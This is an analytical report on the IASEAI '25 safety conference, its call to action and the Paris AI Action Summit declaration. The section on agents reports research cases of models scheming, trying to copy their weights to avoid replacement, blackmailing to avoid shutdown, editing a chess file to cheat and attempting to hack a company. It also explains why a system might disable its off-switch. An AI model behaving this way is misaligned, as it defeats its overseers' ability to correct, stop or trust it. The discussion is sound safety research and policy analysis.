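# IASEAI '25 in Paris: the conference, its ten-point call to action and the AI Action Summit

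## The association, the summit and how the two meetings were related

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a non-profit organisation that works on the safety and ethics of artificial intelligence through policy papers, research and an international membership. Its first conference, IASEAI '25, took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic and social policy. Three days later, France and India opened the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais, also in Paris. The summit brought together heads of state and government, company executives, researchers and civil society groups. The conference produced the association's ten-point call to action, and the summit produced a non-binding declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet.

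The conference was mostly about the dangers of AI and the summit mostly about its uses. The way the two meetings were organised only partly supports the view that the conference was a protest against the summit.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The summit was the third in a series. The British government hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It dealt with the risks from the most capable AI models, including their misuse in cyberattacks and the possibility that people lose control of them. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second in May 2024, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025). The main result of the Seoul meeting was a voluntary promise by sixteen AI developers to publish, before the next summit, frameworks for managing severe risks from their models.

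France then widened the agenda. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance. The three stated objectives were to give more people access to reliable AI, to make AI less damaging to the environment, and to make governance effective and include more countries in it.

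The organisers linked the AI Action Summit to the earlier meetings. In the summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, President Emmanuel Macron named trusted AI, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits", as one of the priorities. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, also described the declaration as building on the earlier ones from Bletchley and Seoul.

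But the balance of topics had changed. Several pages of the press kit promote France as a leader in AI research and business, and one of them presents the country's competitively priced, mainly nuclear electricity as a reason to build data centres there. The programme also included a Business Day for companies and investors. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, wrote in the press kit of "a shift from science fiction to reality". The promises made in Seoul were due at this summit, but the organisers planned only to "take stock" of existing voluntary commitments.

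The summit series also produced a scientific report, the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it after Bletchley, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and Britain published it in January 2025, shortly before the Paris meetings. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Faculty Participate in Global AI Conferences* describes it as a synthesis by 100 experts of the literature on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The report was meant to give governments a common account of the evidence, and it made no policy recommendations.

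The French organisers divided the task of making AI trustworthy into "science, solutions and standards". They credited the Bletchley summit with starting the scientific work and argued that it was time to develop solutions and standards. Many of the people who had gathered at the OECD in the preceding days would have disputed the move to solutions, because they doubted that anyone yet knew how to control the systems that the companies were trying to build.

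### The association and its first conference

IASEAI grew out of the same summit series and disappointment with it. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that later became an affiliate, traces the association to the period after the Bletchley summit, when "momentum towards cooperative AI governance stalled". A steering committee first met in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, to create a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI. The association became a legal entity in November 2024, about three months before its conference.

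Stuart Russell chaired the committee and became the association's president. He is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He has argued for years that the standard way of building AI systems will produce machines that people cannot control. Mark Nitzberg has served as interim executive director, and Amir Banifatemi sits on the board.

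The steering committee had members from Microsoft, IBM and Tsinghua University in Beijing, alongside well-known advocates of AI safety. The council that IASEAI set up later has a similar mix. According to CDAC Network, the members of its community committee include Francesca Rossi of IBM; Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models; and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

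The words "safe and ethical" in the name also bring together two groups of researchers who have often disagreed. AI safety researchers worry mainly about future systems escaping human control, while AI ethics researchers work mainly on present harms such as biased decisions and disinformation. Some ethics researchers regard the concern about future systems as a distraction from these harms.

Much of the money came from the AI safety side. The Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, spoke at the conference, is a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. On 1 February 2025, five days before the conference opened, the institute published *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), which records a grant of $1.85 million for the association's general support. A second grant, of $1.95 million, followed in July 2026, according to another of the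 institute's pages, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). A grant for general support does not show that the funder chose the programme, and the speakers' interests were much broader than the institute's. Still, the association was young and its conference was free, so a sum of that size must have mattered.

Admission was free. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, people attended by invitation after submitting either a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster. Anyone could watch the livestream. The association held more than 40 talks over the two days. ICT4Peace, which took part, reports that there were plenary sessions and separate tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend),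 interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and the control of real systems.

Estimates of attendance vary widely. Soon after the event, a participant reported about 650 people, while CDAC Network later wrote of "thousands of participants". The lower figure fits a two-day meeting in a conference centre much better, and the higher one may include people who watched online.

*IASEAI '25* (2025), by an attendee from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, describes the conference as a gathering primarily of "those already committed to AI safety" and contrasts it with the summit's more politically diverse audience. In *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*, an analyst at the consultancy Forrester reported seeing academics, governments and leading AI vendors but hardly any of the ordinary companies that buy AI. The analyst called this a missed chance, since those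 customers are in a good position to demand safer products.

### Whether it was a counter-conference

The counter-summit held in Paris that week was separate from IASEAI '25. The philosopher Éric Sadin and the Syndicat National des Journalistes, a French journalists' union, held the "contre-sommet de l'IA" on the afternoon of 10 February, as the AI Action Summit opened, at the Théâtre de la Concorde, close to the Grand Palais. Nineteen associations of writers, translators, illustrators, composers and other artists backed it in the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025). They accused the official summit of promoting a technology of control without critical reflection, and objected to the plundering of artists' work and to increasingly precarious jobs.

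IASEAI met before the AI Action Summit and described its conference in relation to it. The text in the Civic Tech Field Guide, which reads like the association's own announcement, places the conference "ahead of the Paris AI Action Summit" and invites experts from universities, civil society, industry, the media and government to discuss the latest developments in AI safety and ethics. The text contains no criticism of the summit.

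The choice of the OECD as host also suggests that the two meetings were connected. The OECD took part in the official summit proceedings, and its *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025), a notice to journalists about the days around the summit, listed the conference first among the highlights. The notice billed the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, as a speaker at IASEAI '25 and said he would attend a round table and the leaders' plenary at the summit. A photograph published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources shows him on stage with Macron at the summit. It is less clear whether he spoke at the conference, as ICT4Peace's account does not include him among the keynote speakers.

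On the second day of the conference, the OECD was due to launch a reporting framework in the same building, its headquarters, according to its list of events. Companies would use the framework to report how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. The announced guests included Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI. The OECD had such a large stake in the summit that it was unlikely to host a protest against it.

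Some participants described IASEAI '25 as one of the summit's side events. IRCAI, a research centre that sent one of its staff, calls it "a side-event to the summit" in its *AI Action Summit 2025 Recap*. The computer scientist Ali Knott also listed it under side events in *Paris AI Summit summary*, the slides for a seminar in New Zealand.

"Side event" also had an official meaning, and it is doubtful that the conference met it. Under the Paris AI Action Summit's *Charter for the official recognition of Side-Events of the AI Action Summit*, organisers had to apply to the summit team, hold their event on 11 February, charge no fee, and agree "to promote the AI Action Summit and its objectives". In return they could use the summit's logo. IASEAI '25 was free, but it fell four days too early. That may not have ruled it out, because the summit team seems to have been flexible about the date. The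 OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* calls a session on 7 February an "official side event". It is unclear whether IASEAI applied for recognition. The participants who used the phrase probably meant only that the conference took place nearby and in the same week.

The official programme is the best evidence of some distance between the two meetings. For 6 and 7 February the French Foreign Ministry named only one event, the conference "AI, Science and Society" at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of engineering schools on a campus south of the city. IP Paris' *AI Action Summit Conference* called it "a key part" of the summit. Bouverot opened it, and Dawn's *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025) treated it as the start of the whole week. The omission of IASEAI '25 is weak evidence by itself, because the press kit introduced the science conference with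 the words "for example" and the ministry also left out more than a hundred other events around the summit. But the government had its own scientific event on those two days, separate from the conference on safety.

The two conferences, held within an hour's journey of each other, also had different outlooks. The one at the Institut Polytechnique was co-chaired by Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, where Russell also works. Dawn reported that on the opening day Jordan dismissed as "hype and hysteria" the claims of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, was close. He accepted that it would come some day. At the OECD on the same days, speaker after speaker treated the prospect of AGI as urgent enough to need rules now. A politician seeking scientists' views could therefore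 have heard incompatible ones at the two conferences.

Even so, the two meetings overlapped. Carnegie Mellon University staff spoke at both. The session that the OECD labelled an official side event took place within the science conference and addressed the level of risk at which a frontier AI system, one of the most advanced, should prompt action. The OECD ran it with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that had grown out of the Bletchley effort. Another invitation-only meeting, AI Safety Connect, followed on 9 February. Safety received a fair amount of attention in Paris that week, though mostly in the days before the leaders met.

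"Counter-conference" is a reasonable description of the emphasis of IASEAI '25, but it misrepresents the conference's relation to the summit. The association took up the subject with which the summit series had begun, just when the French hosts had made it part of one of five themes. The conference was closer to lobbying than to a boycott, because the association hoped to influence the summit and timed its call to action for the eve of the leaders' meeting.

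It is uncertain how many officials were at the conference to be lobbied. Forrester's analyst listed governments among those present, and the United Nations' envoy on technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, gave a talk. But one participant heard that only a couple of the roughly 650 people had any government affiliation. The conference's funding came through only in late 2024, when many senior officials would already have filled their calendars for a crowded week in Paris.

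## What the speakers argued

The officials who came to the OECD heard computer scientists argue that companies were building AI systems nobody knew how to control. Economists, lawyers and journalists argued that the companies themselves were the problem, and would remain so even if the systems worked perfectly.

The association put recordings of the talks online, as ICT4Peace notes, but most of the written accounts come from a handful of people in the audience and are selective. The fullest, SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), is unreliable on names. It places the philosopher Toby Ord at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed the year before, and Nicolas Moës at a "Centre for AI Safety". *The path to safe, ethical AI*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a Toronto research centre with two associates on the programme, lists Ord at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative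 and Moës at The Future Society. SCTY's account of the arguments mostly matches the others, but quotations that appear only there need some caution.

### Safety before release

According to Forrester's analyst, Russell opened by saying that the entire human race was about to board a plane that had to stay in the air forever and had no safety standards. An ordinary plane that develops a fault can land, and engineers can repair it and ground the rest of the fleet. People who hand control to machines more capable than themselves may never get the chance to fix a fault, so somebody has to show that the machines are safe first.

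Russell had used the comparison before. At a 2024 event described in ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he pointed out that a manufacturer needs an airworthiness certificate before it can sell a plane, and that a medicine must first pass clinical trials. He said the main difficulty in doing the same for AI is that nobody can see how a deep-learning system reaches its results. In an interview with Fichou (2025), *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*, he nevertheless demanded such guarantees against mass harm to humans.

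Aviation itself does not meet that standard. Regulators accept a small probability of a crash, which they can estimate from long experience. No comparable estimate exists for a general-purpose AI model, so a sceptic could fairly call Russell's rule a ban in effect. Russell would probably answer that a plane whose risk nobody can estimate should stay on the ground. Benjamin Hilton of the UK AI Safety Institute proposed a less absolute requirement, the "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. High-risk industries already use safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer without demanding certainty.

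Max Tegmark wanted AI companies to submit their most advanced models for inspection before release, much as drug makers submit medicines to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to both Knott's slides and SCTY's notes. He said that drug companies do not tell the FDA that next year's release is inevitable. He added that the sandwich shop next to OpenAI's headquarters had to meet more safety standards than the company's technology did.

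Tegmark also argued that nobody needs AGI. People want AI for healthcare, and tool AI, which is built for bounded tasks under human direction, can meet that need. AGI would add a danger because a very competent system, even without malice or consciousness, could pursue a result that people do not want, and they could not stop it. He therefore called the race between the United States and China a "suicide race". If nobody can control AGI, the winner loses too, so each country has a selfish reason to forbid AGI at home before any treaty exists.

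That last step depends on both governments believing that control is out of reach. A government that thinks its own companies have a fair chance of keeping control, and expects its rival to go ahead anyway, may still prefer to race. It is also hard to keep tool AI separate from agents, since a programmer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by connecting it to other software and letting it run. Approval before release would come too late for a system that caused harm during testing inside the company.

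### Agents and the off-switch

Yoshua Bengio asked whether the world could have the scientific benefits of AI without the risks of autonomous agents. *AI's Fast-Forward Button* (Lusinchi, 2025) reports that Bengio was worried because models had schemed (covertly pursued a goal), tried to escape when told they would be replaced, and cheated at a game they expected to lose.

She does not name the studies, but her descriptions fit two that were well known at the time. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave several models a goal and left documents for them to find, including a notice that the developers would soon replace the model. In some runs the model tried to copy what looked like its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Palisade Research had models play a strong chess engine, and OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited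 the file that stored the position instead of playing on.

The researchers built these situations on purpose, and Apollo often instructed the model to pursue its goal at all costs. The experiments therefore showed that models could behave this way, but gave little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use. Later evidence strengthened Bengio's case. He added to his slides an experiment from June 2025 in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. In November 2026, AIhub (2026) convened researchers to discuss "rogue AI" after an OpenAI model tried to hack Hugging Face, a real company. One of them, Tom Dietterich, thought the word "rogue" was fair in some sense, and compared such models to programs that damage files before anyone can stop them.

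Bengio proposes an alternative he calls "Scientist AI". An abstract published by CERN describes it as a system without goals of its own that tracks its uncertainty, helps researchers and acts as a guardrail on any agents that others build. Tegmark would limit what an AI is for, whereas Bengio would allow it broad knowledge but remove its ability to pursue ends. SCTY's notes blur this difference by attributing the same "tool AI" position to both men, but they correctly date Bengio's change of mind to ChatGPT, as he does himself in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025).

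Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told the conference that there was "a clear technical path to misalignment". Forrester's analyst quotes the claim but not the steps behind it. In the usual argument, developers cannot write down everything people want, so they train a system on a measurable substitute, such as the approval of human raters. A capable system then finds ways to score well that the raters never intended.

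Dragan did not think an off-switch was a sufficient remedy, because a misaligned system cannot achieve its goal once it is off and so has an incentive to avoid shutdown. "The Off-Switch Game", an earlier paper by Dragan, Russell and two colleagues, put this in mathematical form. Let U be the value of an action to a person, which the machine does not know. If the machine acts, the expected value is E[U], and if it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it waits for a person who will stop only harmful actions, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than either. A machine that is uncertain what people want therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. If it is certain that U is positive, it gains nothing by waiting, and any doubt about the person's judgement gives it a reason to disable the switch.

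Dragan added that "null actions", in which a system does nothing, are not always safe either. For example, a self-driving car that stops suddenly on a motorway is dangerous. Dragan, who is in charge of safety at a leading developer, also acknowledged that the field had no standard tests or thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Jaime Fernández Fisac, a robotics researcher at Princeton, extended the criticism to the filters that companies already use. Most of these guardrails check one output at a time, and he argued that they miss the basics of safety-critical decisions. Whether an answer is safe depends on what happens afterwards, both through processes already under way and through the response of the person who reads it. A chatbot could give a distressed user a hundred sympathetic replies that are each harmless but together deepen a delusion. Statistical assurance is also inadequate when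 a single failure could be catastrophic, because a filter that works 99.99 per cent of the time can still miss something irreversible. Lusinchi's is the only published account of this talk, and she misspells his first name, but the argument is standard in robotics, where engineers judge whole trajectories rather than single movements.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. SCTY records only that sentence, which is also the title of a paper she and three colleagues published the same week. The paper ranks AI systems by how much control people give up. The lowest level is a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, and the highest is one that writes and runs its own code beyond any limits set in advance. Each level is more convenient than the one below it but also riskier, because errors compound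 and fewer people are in a position to catch them. Her argument applies to any agent that makes mistakes and has access to enough systems, even one that is not AGI and does not want to survive.

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, reminded the conference that autonomous agents had operated in finance for years. This is a fair point against treating autonomy as new, but trading programs perform narrow tasks and an exchange can halt the market, so they support the case for limited autonomy more than for the unlimited kind that Mitchell opposed.

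### Firms, information and energy

The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that the main problems with AI were social and political. Markets serve the public only when private profit and public benefit coincide, which they often do not. "The reason the invisible hand often seems invisible is that it's not there", SCTY quotes him as saying. His example, according to Knott's slides, was American healthcare. A firm whose interests diverge from society's will build AI that serves the firm, so a system could do harm even if it did exactly what its makers intended. Stiglitz called alignment "essentially impossible", but he meant aligning AI with the good of society through regulation and similar means, not the engineering problem that Dragan discussed.

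He saw trillion-dollar companies as proof that regulation had failed, and expected rapid progress to leave one company dominant. He wanted new regulation, taxes and intellectual property rules, rewards for people who produce reliable information, and public platforms instead of private ones. If he is right that regulation has failed, these changes look harder to make, because companies that have outgrown their regulators can also lobby against new rules.

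Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, described damage that she thought had already happened. Recommender algorithms decide what people see online, and she said the resulting system "rewards lying". She argued that misinformed voters then elect autocrats, first in the Philippines and now in the United States. According to Knott, she pointed at the audience as among those responsible. Phil Chetwynd of the news agency Agence France-Presse called the state of public information an "existential" emergency, applying the safety researchers' word to a present harm. How far algorithms sway elections is disputed, and the published notes contain no evidence for Ressa's claim about elections.

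Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research spoke about energy. She drew on the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If a new model halves the energy used per query but people make three times as many queries, total consumption rises by half. She applied the paradox to DeepSeek, the Chinese model that had just shown how cheaply AI could run. She wanted regulators to demand full accounts of energy sources, emissions and product lifecycles, and suggested bringing climate risks under the EU's AI Act.

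Gillian Hadfield conceded that nobody yet knew the right limits and standards for AI. But she argued that because institutions take a long time to build, governments should start at once on "the capacity for governments to respond and act", and fill in the standards as knowledge improves. This was the best answer any speaker gave to the objection that regulation is premature. SCTY's notes call her idea "adaptive regulatory anchoring", which is the note-taker's term. They also describe her as a law professor at Toronto, but the Schwartz Reisman Institute, with which she is affiliated, lists her as a computer science professor at Johns Hopkins.

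### How far safety and ethics agreed

Two years earlier, when Geoffrey Hinton began to warn publicly about future AI, Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that he was skipping over discrimination and hate speech to worry about "something farther off". In Paris, Forrester's analyst named both of them, along with Dragan and Bengio, as part of an "overwhelming consensus" against pursuing AGI without knowing how to control it.

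The speakers agreed only to a limited extent. Dragan's employer is trying to build AGI and can accept a condition about control. Tegmark did not want AGI at all, and Mitchell objected even to agents well short of it. Solving the control problem would address most of Russell's and Bengio's arguments, but not those of Stiglitz, Ressa and Crawford. Both groups agreed that companies should not be allowed to judge their own products.

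The speakers also left open whose values an AI should follow. One session dealt with social choice, the theory of combining many people's preferences into one decision. Evi Micha showed that the standard model for learning from human comparisons of AI answers, known as Bradley-Terry-Luce, breaks basic principles of fair aggregation, and she proposed new rules. According to Forrester's analyst, some participants thought bias was impossible to remove. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed ranking and combining several measures of fairness, following the political theory of John Rawls.

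### The sceptics at the Institut Polytechnique

The science conference on the same two days drew a larger crowd, with more than 3,800 participants and three French ministers, according to Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among the main speakers.

According to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, LeCun argued that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence. He said a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models have from text. He estimated that the optic nerves have two million fibres, each carrying about a byte a second, which comes to roughly 115 trillion bytes over some 16,000 waking hours. He added that language models lacked lasting memory, planning and an internal model of the world. If dangerous AI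 is a long way off and will work differently, rules written now will not fit it. LeCun had drawn that conclusion in January, when he complained in Free Malaysia Today's *Meta guru urges Europe to gamble more on AI* (2025) of regulations "premature on risks that, in fact, do not exist".

Another of LeCun's reasons was that he did not want a few companies in America or China to control culture and knowledge. He also feared that governments would outlaw openly released models. Meta, then his employer, had a commercial interest in this argument because it gave away its Llama models, but LeCun has repeated the point more fiercely since leaving the company. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he compared those who would block AI as too dangerous to the authorities who resisted the printing press, and called them "medieval obscurantist".

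According to Knott's slides, he was already calling AI regulation "medieval" in February 2025, and said that Europe "has nothing to offer" cutting-edge research. Neither remark appears in the organisers' summary or in HEC Paris' long account. The first sounds like him, but the second fits badly with what he said in January, when he praised Europe's talent and blamed its fear of risk, so the slide may omit a qualification.

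LeCun and Russell both compare AI to aircraft. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun later expected human-level AI within five to ten years and thought careful engineering and regulation would make it safe, as they have made planes safe. He and Russell therefore disagree less about timing than about whether engineers can learn safety as they build. LeCun expects them to, as they did in aviation, but in Russell's analogy the plane never lands, so its builders get no second attempt.

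Hinton and the sceptics disagreed about whether language models understand language. In a remote keynote, Hinton argued that the models understand words much as people do, by adjusting each word's meaning to its context. He said critics who call the models autocomplete forget that people also reconstruct their memories. He also said that copies of a model can share what they learn far faster than people can, which he called a "very scary conclusion". At the other conference, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute said that language models lack understanding and any notion of truth.

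Whether models understand what they do matters less for safety than either side implied, since a model that edits the chess file has cheated whether or not it understands chess. The sceptics also expected too little of language models. LeCun told researchers interested in human-level AI not to work on them, and wanted the field to abandon reinforcement learning, or training by reward. By 2026 he called the models superhuman at translation and some coding, but still not a path to human-level intelligence. Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* describes rapid gains in reasoning and planning, accompanied by more deception and self-preservation.

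Knott's impression that the anti-regulation camp was stronger at the Institut Polytechnique is only partly right. Bengio spoke there too, according to the programme in Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI, Science and Society*. Schölkopf thought society as a whole should decide how to regulate AI, and the political philosopher Danielle Allen wanted to go beyond safety to systems that strengthen democracy. Michael Jordan, the conference's co-chair, wanted regulators to look at equilibria (the stable patterns that emerge when companies, users and machines respond to one another) and leave the underlying algorithms alone. That would rule out much of what Russell and Tegmark proposed, but it is close to Stiglitz's concern with incentives and to Fisac's point that nobody can judge an AI's safety from its outputs alone.

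## The ten-point call to action beside the summit declaration

Although the speakers disagreed on much, IASEAI issued a statement in its own name on 7 February. Russell presented it at the close of the conference, and the association posted it on its website. None of the main accounts by participants lists all ten points, so only about half can be compared with the summit declaration.

### What the call asked for

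The Schwartz Reisman Institute names three of IASEAI's demands: recognition of how significant the new developments in AI were, prevention of institutional and social disruption caused by AI, and more publicly funded research. A later summary adds global cooperation and binding safety standards. The demand for binding standards matters most for the comparison with the summit. It is among the less well attested demands, though it fits what Russell and Tegmark had argued from the stage.

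Some of these demands are much easier to check than others. A minister could meet the demand for recognition with one sentence in a speech. Research funding is easy to check because budgets are public, but unless the full text specifies an amount and a subject, any increase would count, including money for making AI more capable. Preventing social disruption is the vaguest demand. It could cover Ressa's concerns about elections or Stiglitz's about monopolies, and success would mean that no such disruption occurred.

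Binding standards would require the most work. A legislature would have to pass a law, and a regulator would need tests to apply and the power to keep a failing system off the market. As Dragan had acknowledged, no standard tests existed, so a government that accepted the demand in full would first have had to fund the science of measurement. This strengthens the call's request for public research.

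Accounts differ slightly on whom the association was addressing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute and SCTY both list lawmakers, academics and the public, while the Center for AI Policy lists policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. The first version is more likely because two accounts share it. Either way, only lawmakers could make a safety standard binding, though companies can make promises, as they had already done in Seoul.

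According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the association based the call on the research presented and the discussions held at the conference. No account mentions a vote or signatures, so the call was IASEAI's position rather than an agreement among the attendees or their employers, and it was not binding. Russell said the world must act decisively to ensure that highly capable AI "is not the last event in human history", but also said that the cooperative spirit of the summit series gave him hope.

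Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had already set out the main demands more precisely in Venice in September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists Hinton, Bengio and Hadfield among the participants. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers of the most advanced AI would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. An international body could later set standards for these checks, and countries could refuse market access to developers who did not comply. The known parts of IASEAI's call are less specific, but its point about social disruption includes the ethics researchers' concerns.

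### A declaration finished before the conference

The call came too late to affect the wording of the summit declaration. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025), the European Commission showed drafts to the member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted the final version on 4 February, two days before IASEAI '25 opened. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that all the member states had approved it by 19:09 on 6 February. Russell presented the call the next day. Lobbying for a sentence about loss of control would have had to take place in January, when the association was about two months old.

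At least one sentence changed after that. In the Council of the European Union's version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, the participants say they "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, they only take note of discussions in international forums.

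The mapping had been a substantial project. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations that met for seven months. Singh and Verdier, the group's Indian and French co-chairs, released that statement separately. It is unclear why the sentence about the mapping disappeared, but governments that would not keep even a reference to a map of existing rules were very unlikely to accept new binding ones.

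### What the governments declared

The declaration is a short text with six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs and labour markets
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- international cooperation on governance

Three initiatives accompany them. Founding members launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared projects in areas such as data, computing power, training and audit. The signatories also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and backed a network of observatories on AI and work.

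The declaration is what EU officials call a "non-binding instrument", so a government that signed it and then did nothing would break no legal obligation. A footnote limits it to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits, excluding military systems.

The summit declaration has a three-sentence paragraph on safety. The signatories first accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They then commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In the last sentence, they promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. These are the paragraph's only promises, and neither has a deadline or anyone responsible for it.

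Knott concluded that the declaration has nothing concrete on AI risks and safety and leaves out the International AI Safety Report. He is right about the report. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but that is a separate United Nations project. He is very nearly right about safety in general, because the only risk the declaration identifies is to information, and it includes no measure to reduce that risk. Olson, in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, similarly called the declaration a vague agreement that does almost nothing to make the technology safer.

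According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the summit's work on trust in AI covered the report, the network of national AI safety institutes and the companies' Seoul commitments. The governments still agreed on a declaration that names none of the three.

### Where the two texts meet

The two documents differ most on binding standards and severe risks. IASEAI wanted binding rules for companies, while the governments noted companies' voluntary commitments. The word "risks" occurs once in the declaration, in the phrase about information. The signatories did not mention loss of control, AGI or the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, although the first summit in the series, at Bletchley, had addressed such dangers.

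The preference for open models also departs from the safety researchers' position. The signatories described their solutions as "focusing on open AI models", meaning models that others can download and adapt. Open models help countries and universities that cannot afford to build their own, and outsiders can examine them for faults. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, a situation similar to the one in Russell's aeroplane analogy. The declaration does not say how to weigh these benefits against that risk.

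The declaration commits no money to research. The Public Interest AI Platform could pay for some of what IASEAI wanted, since audit is on its list, but its purpose is to spread useful AI rather than to find out whether advanced systems are controllable. The texts are closer on global cooperation. The governments reaffirmed plans for the United Nations scientific panel and a UN Global Dialogue on AI governance. These plans are more definite than a general appeal to cooperate, but a panel that assesses evidence and a forum for discussion cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The Venice group had wanted a body that could eventually help enforce standards.

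Much of the declaration deals with energy, jobs and access to AI for poorer countries, none of which appear in the participants' descriptions of the call. Some of the points they did not describe may cover these subjects, and "social disruption" could easily include unemployment. The new energy observatory was a small step towards the disclosure Crawford had asked for at the conference, though the declaration gives it no power to make companies hand over their figures.

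The governments' priorities match the concerns of one half of the conference fairly well. Stiglitz had warned about market concentration, Ressa about information and Crawford about energy, and all three subjects are in the declaration, if only as aims. The timetable rules out the conference as the cause of this match. Russell, Bengio and Tegmark had warned about systems that people cannot control, and almost nothing in the declaration addresses those warnings.

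## How governments, participants and the press responded

The summit declaration committed its signatories to very little, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Their refusals dominated the news from Paris. The call to action, which IASEAI had issued four days earlier, drew hardly any visible response.

### Who signed and who refused

Published counts of the signatories range from 57 to 61, mostly because people counted different things. The Élysée's press text of 11 February has 58 numbered entries for countries but lists Estonia twice, so it names 57. It also lists 15 organisations, including one company, Hugging Face. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has Estonia once and adds Cambodia, making 58 countries, and the European Union and the African Union Commission bring the total to 60. Cambodia probably signed late, since the Élysée told Reuters that more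 countries might join after the event.

The best count of countries that signed the summit's declaration is 58. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 61, which matches neither list of signatories. That figure may come from the Élysée's numbering, where the European Commission is number 61.

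The United States at first gave no reason for not signing the declaration. CSIS reports that American officials disliked its emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that Washington had also made it a condition that the text leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The published declaration omits existential risk but covers the other two. If the Times was right, American pressure may partly explain why the governments avoided the subject of severe risks, though the French hosts had their own reasons for playing them down.

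Britain objected that the text was too weak. A government spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans, and pointed out that Britain had signed other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. In July 2025 the minister for gambling and heritage, Twycross (2025), repeated the government's explanation almost word for word to a member of the House of Lords, and added that the government still intended to legislate on AI.

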